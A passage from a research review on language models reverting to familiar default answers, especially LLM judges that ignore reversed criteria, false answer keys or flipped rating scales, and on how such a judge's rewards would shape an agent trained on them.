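This seems to conflict with the world-capitals result, where frequent facts were harder to override. The two results may be compatible because exposure and reliability tend to rise together in ordinary text, while the game varies them separately. A country that appears often in text is paired with the same capital nearly every time, so with more exposure the model also learns that the fact is reliable.

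#### What reinforcement learning changed

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The models moved towards the better choice in each situation, even though the key earns most of the rewards and training could have strengthened that default everywhere. With the reliable rule, the hammer's share of choices fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. With the unreliable rule, it rose from 67% to 84% after one failure.

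The result was different when the corpus rarely showed a timely switch to the hammer. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs trained with small groups of attempts learned it. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions. Training even reduced the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half.

The default wins because of the training method, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so it learns to switch away from the default only from groups where at least one attempt switches and succeeds. If a single attempt does so with probability *q*, a group of *N* attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

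The standard budget of 102,400 attempts makes 6,400 groups of 16. If *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of groups with at least one success is about 102. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, it is about 10. In the experiments, runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance was 50% with 35 expected successful groups and 90% with 80. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

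In each training run, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

The thresholds come from this small game, and a first test on a real pretrained model was more limited. OLMo-3-7B switched after one failure 95% of the time for rules with a weak prior and 74% of the time for rules with a strong one, but it could not play whole games well enough to be trained further. The evidence for the changed rule also comes from failed attempts rather than an instruction. The game therefore shows how a learned default can persist, but not how a model weighs a written statement that the default no longer holds.

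### Difficulty, charity or conventions taught later?

Default answers may have causes other than a strong prior. The stated task may be too hard, the model may be responding to what the user probably meant rather than the literal instruction, or its developers may have trained it to follow conventions after pretraining.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because models revert even when the stated answer is easy. Writing "London" only requires copying a word from the prompt, and using a hammer takes as many steps in the game as using a key. In longer tasks, such as addition in base 9, difficulty may add to the effect of the prior because the changed rule is harder to carry out. If the prior causes the errors, models should do better on an equally hard task that has no familiar rule. If difficulty causes them, models should do just as badly.

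A charitable reader gives the default answer because the premise looks like a slip. That answer is better only if a slip is more likely than not. Charity therefore justifies naming Warsaw, since the prompt makes a false claim and never asks the model to assume it. It doesn't justify letting "permanently infertile" rabbits breed, because that wording is unlikely to be a slip. Fouilhé and colleagues found that all 31 models accepted a false fact more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens supported it. Charity could explain this, since a slip rarely runs to a paragraph, but the passage also gives the model more text to copy.

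*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes between a claim from a fallible source, which an ideal reasoner drops once enough evidence contradicts it, and an instruction to assume something, which it follows whatever the evidence. An experimenter could use this distinction to test whether models revert out of charity, by presenting the same premise both ways and then adding contrary evidence. A model that reverts out of charity should abandon the claim and keep the assumption, while one that abandons both is not considering the user's intentions. For a stricter test, the designers of the text game could add written notices that a rule has changed, make a known share of them false, and check whether the model trusts the notices as much as that share warrants.

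If conventions taught after pretraining caused reversion, a model should revert more after that training than before it. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this on six kinds of fact. Later training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models and 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The researchers gave every model plain text without its usual chat format, which may have affected the trained versions. These conventions still can't be the origin of reversion on such facts, because models that had only been pretrained reverted too, as they did with flipped labels.

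In the game, reinforcement learning weakened the default where departing from it succeeded often enough, and strengthened it where success was too rare. It could also strengthen the default in a full-sized model if the developer's training tasks seldom reward answers that follow an unusual premise, which might explain why the effects differ between families. Testing this would require training two copies of the same pretrained model on tasks that differ only in how often an unusual premise leads to the rewarded answer.

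## Do language-model judges follow criteria that contradict their own?

A judge's default answer is the verdict it would give by its usual standards or from its own knowledge, regardless of the stated criteria. Judging could be easier than answering because the judge only has to recognise the right output, not produce it. In tests from 2023 to 2026, the strongest judges generally followed unusual criteria when the prompt stated them plainly, but many others did worse than guessing.

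### Preferring the unhelpful answer

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of outputs. In each pair, only one output follows the given instruction, but the other may look more polished. The judge has to pick the one that follows the instruction.

In an extra test in the appendix, the correct choice is the unhelpful output. The researchers took ordinary instructions with helpful outputs and had GPT-4 write an unhelpful output for each. They prefixed each instruction with a request for an unhelpful response. The judges compared each pair twice, with the order of the outputs swapped the second time. They did the same under the original instructions, where the helpful output is correct.

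The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Every prompt included some general rules, such as prioritizing whether an output follows the instruction. For the last column, the judge first wrote its own criteria for a good output and its own answer to the instruction.

| Judge | Original instruction | Negated instruction | Negated, with reasoning | Negated, with own criteria and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
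| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 98.3 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 99.2 | 84.7 | 29.7 | 83.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 87.3 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 99.2 | 20.3 | 33.1 | 69.5 |
| Falcon 180B | 97.5 | 9.3 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.2 | 5.9 | 19.5 | 16.1 |

All six judges could identify the helpful output. Llama 2 still chose it 94% of the time when instructed to do the opposite. Guessing would have picked it 50% of the time, so this is clear evidence that Llama 2 reverted, whereas GPT-4 hardly did.

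The two ChatGPT versions' scores are probably too low, because Zeng and colleagues discarded candidate pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right. This may have made the remaining pairs harder for the other judges too.

Asking for reasoning made two of the better judges much worse. The March version of ChatGPT fell from 84.7% to 29.7%. In its written reasoning, it often left out the request for an unhelpful response and argued that the other output was more helpful, which was correct but irrelevant.

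Two companion tests use other unusual instructions. One asks for sums in base 9, which GPT-4 had done poorly when solving them itself. For 75 + 48, the right answer is 134. The competing output is presented as base-9 work but adds in base 10 and gets 123. GPT-4 preferred the correct output in only 21.3% of comparisons, compared with 63.9% when the same sums were in base 10. When GPT-4 first wrote its own criteria and answer, those figures rose to 93.5% and 94.4%.

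The low score on base 9 isn't typical of GPT-4, because the researchers chose sums that it had failed to solve when given few or no worked examples. With the basic prompt, the other judges mostly picked an output by its position, so they scored close to 50% in both bases. Those scores don't show whether the judges reverted to default answers.

The other companion test adds an arbitrary constraint, such as a response of exactly 23 words or one without the letter "f". The prompt makes this the first priority and allows the response to sacrifice quality. A weak model wrote the output that met the constraint, and the competing output was usually better in other respects. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 scored 46.6% and the other judges scored 19% to 38%. Language models are bad at counting words and letters, but a judge that guessed because it couldn't check the constraint would score about 50%.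 The lower scores suggest that the weaker judges judged by quality instead.

### Marking answers against a false key

Judges often mark answers against a reference answer. When the reference is false, the judge has to mark from a premise that contradicts what it learned in training. In January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested thirteen judges this way in *Judging Against the Reference*, using about 3,450 questions from four collections.

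The researchers replaced each reference answer in two main ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question, such as one person's name for another's. The reference for a question about the best goalkeeper changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap used a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to be believable, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept only the plausible swaps that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

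For each question they also prepared two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false reference. The judge marked both candidates under both references. An answer that matches the reference in the prompt should count as correct, and the other as incorrect. The main measure is

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original references − accuracy with the swapped references.

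Llama-3.3-70B, for example, graded 96.0% of answers to science questions correctly with the original references and 36.2% with randomly swapped ones, a gap of 59.8 points. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for two of the four collections.

| Judge | General knowledge, random swap | General knowledge, plausible swap | Science, random swap | Science, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
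| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Large gaps appeared mainly in judges without extended reasoning, although Lee and colleagues write that all judges showed substantial drops. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any collection, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had a much smaller gap than the ordinary version.

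Their account of model size also needs a qualification. Larger judges did not have consistently smaller gaps, and on general knowledge Qwen2.5-32B had a larger gap than Qwen2.5-7B (30.4 against 23.7 points). But on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, the random-swap gap shrank with size in the same family, from 15.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.2 at 32 billion and 7.3 at 72 billion.

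#### Three ways to mark wrongly

The gap doesn't show how the judges used the false key, so the next table reports the two candidate answers separately, for science questions after a random swap. A judge that follows the key should always accept the answer that matches it and always reject the other.

| Judge | Accepted the answer matching the false key (%) | Accepted the true answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
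| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Qwen2.5-72B came closest to full reversion, accepting the true answer in most cases even though the key contradicted it. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, as if an answer had to agree with both the key and the facts. The small reasoning model accepted most answers, both true and false, as if agreeing with either the key or the facts were enough. The default verdicts are to accept true answers and reject false ones, so GPT-4o followed its own knowledge when it rejected false answers and the key when it rejected true ones.

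#### Does the judge's own belief cause the gap?

The researchers ran a control in which the new reference agreed with the judge. They asked each judge the questions directly, selected those where its answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The accuracy gap nearly vanished on general-knowledge questions. The judges could therefore apply a replaced reference, and neither the format nor the marking task explains the large gaps elsewhere.

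The control is less decisive than it looks. In these cases the original reference contradicted the judge's answer, yet the judges marked about as accurately with it as they did with their own answer as the reference. A judge that always followed its own belief would have marked less accurately with the original. Perhaps the judges were unsure of their answers, or recognised the original as right when they saw it. The failure seems to require a firm belief or a very implausible reference, since a difference alone between the reference and the judge's answer evidently doesn't produce it.

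Other results support that reading. The gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a judge is less likely to have learned firmly. It was also larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Yu and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with false capitals: models were less likely to accept Beijing than Palikir.

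#### Changing the judge's prompt

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy gap in points.

| Prompt | Science, random swap | Science, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Solved examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |

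Telling the judges to rely solely on the reference removed about 30% of the gap in both random-swap columns. Some of the errors may therefore have come from judges reasonably treating absurd reference answers as mistakes. Most of the gap remained even though the instruction ruled out correcting for such mistakes.

On three of the four collections, all except PopQA, written reasoning helped with plausible references and hurt with random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o's verdict was right without reasoning but wrong with it. In every case, the reasoning relied on facts that contradicted the reference. For example, one reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o noted that the reference was wrong, named Shere Khan instead and marked an answer that matched the reference as incorrect. Because the researchers chose only cases where reasoning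 had made the verdict wrong, the sample shows how the error happens but not how often.

Asking GPT-4o to reason is evidently not the same as using a model trained to reason, given how well GPT-5 and the larger reasoning version of Qwen3 did.

### Reversed criteria for medical answers

Unlike a false answer key, which changes a fact, a reversed criterion changes what the judge should reward, so it is closer to an unusual goal. In September 2026, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. Clinicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a judge decides whether an answer satisfies or violates a criterion.

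The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations and took answers from two small open models, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote a reversed version of one criterion per conversation. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then assessed the same answer against each version. Their main measure is

flip rate = verdicts that changed as the reversed criterion required ÷ all pairs of verdicts.

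The flip rate was 16.8% for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. If every reversal had called for the opposite verdict, a perfect judge would have flipped 100% of the time. Taken at face value, these rates mean the judge ignored the reversal in most cases.

| Verdicts on the two criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 168 | 322 |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 | 31 |
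| "Violated" both times | 824 | 646 |

Nearly all the failures are of one kind. The judge decided that the answer violated the original criterion and also violated its reverse.

A judge can be right to decide that an answer meets neither a criterion nor its reverse. Suppose a criterion asks for the correct starting dose of a drug, and the reversed version asks for an incorrect one. An answer that gives no dose meets neither. Only a strict negation, such as "does not give the correct starting dose", guarantees that exactly one version holds. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the intended meaning, but an answer can still fail both a criterion and its opposite in the ordinary sense. This will happen more often with weaker answers, and both sets of answers came from small models.

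The counts also permit a comparison with chance. For Gemma's answers, the judge found one version of the criterion satisfied in 13.3% of cases and the other in 5.1%. If its two verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would differ in

0.133 × 0.949 + 0.867 × 0.051 = 17.0%

of cases. The actual figure was 16.8%. For Llama's answers, the same calculation gives 32.7%, against an actual 32.2%.

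A judge that tended to keep its first verdict would have changed its answer less often than this, and one that applied the reversal correctly would have changed it more often. A mix of the two tendencies across conversations could produce these totals, but they look like those of a judge that treated the two criteria as unrelated questions and usually answered "violated". They are evidence that this judge was unreliable, and only weak evidence that it reverted to its usual standards.

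#### The same judge with ordinary criteria

A companion test kept the criterion fixed and reversed the answer instead. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The judge gave both answers the expected verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It reversed the verdicts in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the remaining 44.4%.

Since nothing in this test was unusual, either the judge was already poor at applying ordinary criteria or Mistral-7B often failed to write answers that differed as intended. Either problem would also lower the flip rate when the criterion is reversed. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, so the model's output can vary between runs. Without a second run on the unchanged criterion, nobody can tell how many verdicts would have changed without the reversal.

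Bagaria and colleagues also found that a classifier given only the criterion, without the answer, predicted the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where 50% is chance. Some of this predictability is harmless, since some criteria are harder to meet than others and their wording shows it. But criteria that the judge marked as violated contained the word "not" more often, and reversing a criterion often adds a "not". A judge that links "not" with failure could therefore mark both versions as violated.

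The experiment tests one judge with 7 billion parameters, and it gives no evidence that GPT-5 or a later model would have similar flip rates. It would be more informative with a strong judge, strict negations and a repeated run.

### Reversing the numbers on the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, included the repeated run that the HealthBench test lacked. Their audit, from November 2026, changed the numbers on a rating scale and left the criteria alone. Where the usual scale had "5 = Excellent", the reversed scale had "1 = Excellent". They converted each reversed score back with

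converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score,

which is 6 minus the score on a five-point scale. An excellent summary should get 5 on the usual scale and 1 on the reversed one, and the 1 converts back to 5.

Each judge rated every item three times, twice on the usual scale and once on the reversed one. From these ratings the researchers calculated two shares and a difference:

- A_floor is the share of items with the same score in both ratings on the usual scale.
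- A_flip is the share with the same score on the usual scale and, after conversion, on the reversed scale.
- The deficit is A_floor − A_flip.

The deficit estimates the share of scores that changed because of the reversal, beyond those that change when the judge simply repeats the task. Google's Gemma-4-31B, rating summaries from the SummEval collection, had an A_floor of 0.977 and an A_flip of 0.808. Out of every 1,000 ratings, about 23 changed on a plain repeat and 192 changed after the reversal, so the deficit is 0.169.

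The table shows six of the seven judges on the same collection.

| Judge | A_floor | A_flip | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Gemma-4-31B's deficit is four times GPT-5.4's, even though the two models' scores matched about equally often after the reversal. Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when nothing changes, so its disagreements after the reversal are mostly due to the reversal. Without the repeated run, the two models would look equally robust.

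The deficit was above 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and in 25 of those 30 the 95% interval was also entirely above zero. Kim and colleagues chose 0.02 as a threshold for practical importance, not as a statistical test. Using a larger model did not help, as Qwen3.5-122B had larger deficits than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

The deficit counts any change in score, regardless of size. A judge that ignores the new labels and gives an excellent summary a 5, which converts to 1, is counted the same as a judge that switches between "excellent" and "good" and is off by one point. The deficit also misses some reversion, because a middling score of 3 converts to 3 whether or not the judge applied the reversed scale.

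The rankings of the systems that wrote the summaries help distinguish these cases. A judge that ignored the reversal throughout would have ranked the systems in the opposite order. On SummEval, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.82 to 0.96 for all seven judges, so they had mostly used the new scale as instructed, and the usual meaning of the numbers affected a minority of scores. The lowest correlation was 0.29, for GPT-4o mini on another benchmark, BiGGen-Bench.

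Six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit when rating whether a summary was consistent with its source text, and larger deficits when rating coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check something against a text than when they must form an overall impression, but GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern.

The audit reverses the rating scale but keeps the same standard of quality, so the judge only has to give an excellent summary a different number. This is closer to redefining π than to asking for unhelpful answers. A judge that does only slightly worse on the reversed scale might still fail to reward what it normally penalises, and averaging the scores from both directions, as the researchers recommend, would not change that.

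### Filling a gap or overriding a rule

Sometimes a judge applies its own standards because the criteria leave the verdict open. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, describe two answers about how to get to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single way in no more than 12 words. The rubric, or list of criteria, rewards all four features but doesn't give their weights. If the first two features count for 0.35 each and the other two for 0.15 each, the first answer wins 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

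A judge that names a winner here has added its own standard. This isn't reversion, just as it wasn't with the contract question that left "Trademarks" undefined.

Pan and colleagues separated the two situations by using pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as arithmetic. A program could check each answer against five criteria. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs, each in both orders, in which each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. When the prompt did not say how to weigh the criteria, the model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 comparisons. In 119 of those, its response didn't include the weighting it had assumed, so a reader could not have told that the verdict depended on a standard the model had added.

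The second prompt stated that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and that the judge must otherwise declare no winner. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in none of the 400 comparisons under this prompt, down from 176 under the first. It was not just declining to choose, because it also got all 400 control comparisons right under both prompts. The required output format changed too, which may have contributed, but the size of the drop leaves little doubt that this judge would follow the rule when given it. A test that omitted the rule would have made the judge seem to disregard its criteria.

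Weaker judges broke the rule even when it was explicit. Six open models without extended reasoning were given the same rule, which also banned deciding by the majority of criteria. The prompt stated which answer was better on each criterion, so the models did not have to read the answers. All six were correct on every case with a clear winner or a complete tie. But across 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, the share in which a model wrongly named a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

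To see what the judges were following, the researchers swapped the two answers and had the judges choose again. In 577 cases a judge picked the same answer both times, and in every one it was the answer that was better on more criteria. Counting criteria is a natural way to compare answers, but the prompt had forbidden it, so these choices fit the definition of reversion.

Many of the other violations do not come from a rival standard. With the answers shown in both orders, GLM-4-9B, which broke the rule most often, picked the same answer for 176 conflicts and the same position for 766. Most of its unsupported verdicts therefore came from a preference for the first or second position.

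Extended reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Three models using it named a winner in only 2 of 9,720 conflicts and still got every control right. The answers were already scored, so the models only had to apply a short rule, and their reasoning had little opportunity to bring in other considerations.

Pan and colleagues tested the judges on 23 pairs of real answers from a collection of human ratings. In each pair, four raters agreed that each answer was better than the other on at least one of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Under the explicit rule, neither answer should win. GPT-6.1-sol nevertheless named a winner in 16 of 45 valid comparisons, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Whenever they did, the judge's own scores for the separate criteria showed no conflict, so its verdict followed from them. The judges had followed the rule for combining scores but had scored the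 answers differently from the raters. A check that only compares a judge's verdict with its own reported scores would miss this difference.

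## What would such a judge teach an agent with an unusual objective?

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, its errors can change what an agent learns. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Reward Design with Language Models*, using GPT-3 as the judge and training small, separate programs as the agents. They gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective and the agent's behaviour, then asked whether the behaviour met the objective. The agent received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

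For the main tests, the researchers also wrote each objective as an exact rule, which the judge never saw. They used these rules to check the judge's labels and the trained agent's behaviour. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Task | Judge's labels | Agent trained by the judge | Agent trained on the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91 | 90 | 100 |
| Matrix games | 61 | 88 | 100 |
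| Negotiation | 90 | 80 | 84 |

### How unusual were the objectives?

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. The agent played the second role for users with different preferences. Some users rejected offers below 30% or 60% of the sum, some rejected unfair offers below $10 or $100, and one kind rejected everything except an equal split. The prompt conveyed the preference through ten marked examples, or through one example with a short explanation. Removing the explanation from the single-example prompt lowered the accuracy of the labels by about 32 points and that of the agents by 29 points.

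Some of these preferences are odd. A user who insists on an equal split turns down 70% of the money, yet GPT-3 labelled this objective perfectly. But people are known to reject unfair offers, and no user in the experiment wanted as little money as possible.

The matrix games were four standard two-player games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt listed the four possible outcomes with their payoffs and asked which of them satisfied a named objective:

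- the greatest total payoff
- equal payoffs
- the highest possible payoff for the worse-off player
- Pareto-optimality, where neither player can gain without the other losing.

These aims are all familiar and widely approved. The agents did better than the labels because a label counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome, while an agent needed to find only one correct outcome.

Kwon and colleagues also scrambled the games by attaching the usual payoffs to different pairs of actions. In Chicken, for example, the outcome that normally pays both players 2 now paid one of them 3 and the other 1. The prompt still stated every payoff, so a judge that read them could answer just as well. Compared with a prompt that gave no objective, naming the objective raised label accuracy by 48 points in the usual games but only 36 in the scrambled ones. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 remembered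 the usual payoffs, which would mean it reverted to a familiar game but not to a different goal.

The negotiation task comes closest to a reversed goal. Two agents divided books, hats and balls, and each agent had private values for the items. The usual aim is to win points, but under the "Push-Over" objective the agent had to end up with fewer points than its partner. GPT-3's prompt contained three sample negotiations, each with a "yes" or "no" and an explanation. Push-Over agents trained with GPT-3 as the judge finished 2.95 points behind on average, while those trained to be "Competitive" finished 2.92 points ahead.

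In a pilot study, ten users chose a negotiating style and marked three examples of it. The researchers trained one agent with these examples and another with every "yes" and "no" swapped. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users rated the first agent 3.72 for matching their style and the second 1.56. If the judge had ignored the swapped answers, the two agents should have scored about the same.

These results show that a language model can train an agent toward an unusual goal, even toward losing. They are less informative about reversion, because the prompts in the negotiation task contained worked examples and "push-over" is an ordinary word for an unusual way to negotiate. The judge was also text-davinci-002, which had followed flipped labels more closely than the other models in the 2023 comparison, so it may have been unusually easy to steer.

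### A judge whose expectations help

A judge's expectations can also correct an agent. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) describes training a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. The mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, because both earn the same reward. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it shows only when the cheese is somewhere else.

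Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese in random places. They had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the runs in 1,800 pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it for the rest of the training.

They repeated this in ten settings, which differed in how far the cheese could lie from the corner during training. In seven, the mouse found the cheese in new mazes more successfully than a mouse trained only on the original reward, and in the other three it did equally well. The method did not help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place.

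GPT-4 Turbo was far better at judging paths through a maze than at finding them. It correctly decided whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, where guessing would give 50%, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. The judging task was also easy for a model with strong expectations, because a mouse in a maze normally wants the cheese and the prompt confirmed that goal. The experiment does not show what would happen if the user wanted the mouse to go to the corner and leave the cheese alone.

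In some runs, Nait El Barj and Sautory gave equal weight to the judge's reward and the original one. When the cheese had stayed close to the corner in training, this mixture worked no better than the original reward alone. They attribute this to the original reward outweighing the judge's mild penalties. A judge that partly reverts would also mix two objectives, but unintentionally.

### When the reward mixes two objectives

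Let *u* be the score that a behaviour deserves under the user's objective, and *d* the score it would get under the judge's default. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight of the default. The judge's average reward is then

reward = (1 − *w*)*u* + *wd*.

If the default is the exact opposite of what the user wants, *d* equals −*u*, and the formula becomes

reward = (1 − *w*)*u* − *wu* = (1 − 2*w*)*u*.

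For the user who wants a chess program that loses gracefully to beginners, suppose a graceful loss deserves a reward of 1 and a win deserves −1. With *w* at 0.2, the judge gives the loss 0.6 and the win −0.6, so the agent still learns to lose. With *w* at 0.5, both get 0 and the agent learns nothing from the reward. With *w* at 0.7, the loss gets −0.4 and the win gets 0.4, so training produces a program that beats beginners.

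The formula covers two kinds of judge, which give the same average reward. One blends the default objective with the user's in every score, and the other uses only the default on a random share *w* of occasions and only the user's objective on the rest.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a matching result for pass-or-fail rewards. They studied the same kind of group-based training as in the game with the key and the hammer. In their analysis, the direction of learning depends on

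*J* = share of good attempts rewarded − share of bad attempts rewarded.

If each verdict is wrong with probability *e*, then *J* is (1 − *e*) − *e*, or 1 − 2*e*, which is the factor in the chess example with *e* in place of *w*. Good behaviour spreads as long as *J* is positive, with a lower positive value mainly slowing learning, but bad behaviour spreads once *J* is negative.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and changed some of the rewards at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows the percentage it solved afterwards.

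| Correct programs rewarded (%) | Incorrect programs rewarded (%) | *J* | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 60 | −0.1 | 0.16 |

A slightly misleading reward nearly wiped out the model's ability to solve these problems. In the chess example, *J* would be −0.1 at a *w* of 0.55. The model's decline may have had a second cause, since Rad and colleagues note that a failing model may write answers that exceed the length limit, and these receive no reward even if they are correct. Training was also too short to confirm that the noisy runs with a positive *J* would catch up with the clean one.

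Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. According to the same analysis, this penalty can prevent a complete collapse, but it cannot make a misleading reward teach the right behaviour.

A real judge's *w* would probably vary between situations. The judge might follow the chess user's wishes in short games and revert in long ones. The agent could then learn to lose short games and win long ones, even if the average *w* over all games were well below 0.5.

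### Why a flip rate is not *w*

A measured flip rate is a different quantity from *w*, so we can't read one directly from the other. If the share of unflipped verdicts in the medical test were the weight of the default, an agent trained by that judge would learn the opposite of what the reversed criterion rewards.

However, most of the verdicts that failed to flip were "violated" under both versions. A judge that answers "violated" to everything has a flip rate of zero, but it gives every behaviour the same reward, so an agent trained by it would learn nothing. This corresponds to a *w* of 0.5, not 1.

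An agent also learns nothing from the rewards of a judge that decides by coin toss. Such a judge changes its verdict half the time, whatever the criterion, so a flip rate of 50% can have the same effect on training as one of 0%.

A pass-or-fail verdict can also hide how the judge weighed the objectives. Suppose one judge gives the default objective a weight of 0.4 and passes whichever behaviour scores higher. It would flip every verdict as required, while a judge with a weight of 0.6 would flip none. Their assessments differ only a little, but they produce opposite rewards.

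To estimate *w* for training, a researcher needs cases where the user's objective and the default favour different behaviours. Let *a* be the share of behaviours favoured by the user that the judge rewards, and *b* the share of behaviours favoured by the default that it rewards. With opposed objectives and rewards of 0 or 1, the difference *a* − *b* equals 1 − 2*w*, so

*w* = (1 − *a* + *b*) ÷ 2.

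If the judge must pick one of two outputs, *w* is the share of cases in which it picks the wrong one. The test that asked judges to prefer an unhelpful output had this design. Subtracting each judge's accuracy from 1 gives a *w* of about 0.94 for Llama 2 70B and 0.025 for GPT-4. Used as a source of reward, Llama 2 would have trained an agent to be helpful against the user's wishes, while GPT-4 would have trained it as asked. These values hold only for the outputs in the test, and an agent may learn behaviours that the judge assesses differently.

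### Objectives that mostly agree

A user's objective is rarely the exact opposite of the default. The chess user still wants legal moves, sensible play and a game that finishes. Suppose a researcher compares 100 pairs of games, and in 90 of them the same game is better under both the user's objective and the default. In the other 10, one game is a quick win over a beginner and the other is a close loss.

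A judge that ignores the user's instruction gets the 90 shared pairs right and the 10 contested pairs, where the instruction changes the answer, wrong. Its accuracy is 90%. A judge that follows the instruction but makes random mistakes on a tenth of all pairs has the same accuracy, but it gets about 9 of the 10 contested pairs right.

A judge with a higher overall score can still do no better than guessing on the contested pairs. A judge with 95% accuracy makes five errors, and if all five are among the ten contested pairs, it gets only half of those pairs right. In this example, accuracy must exceed 95% to guarantee that the judge favours the user's objective on most of the contested pairs.

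The Ultimatum Game has the same structure. Suppose a judge rejects any offer below half the sum and the user rejects any offer below 60%. They disagree only about offers between 50% and 60%. If offers are spread evenly from nothing to the full sum, the judge labels 90% of them correctly while ignoring the user. GPT-3's average of 91% in that game is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although its perfect score on equal splits suggests it did use the examples.

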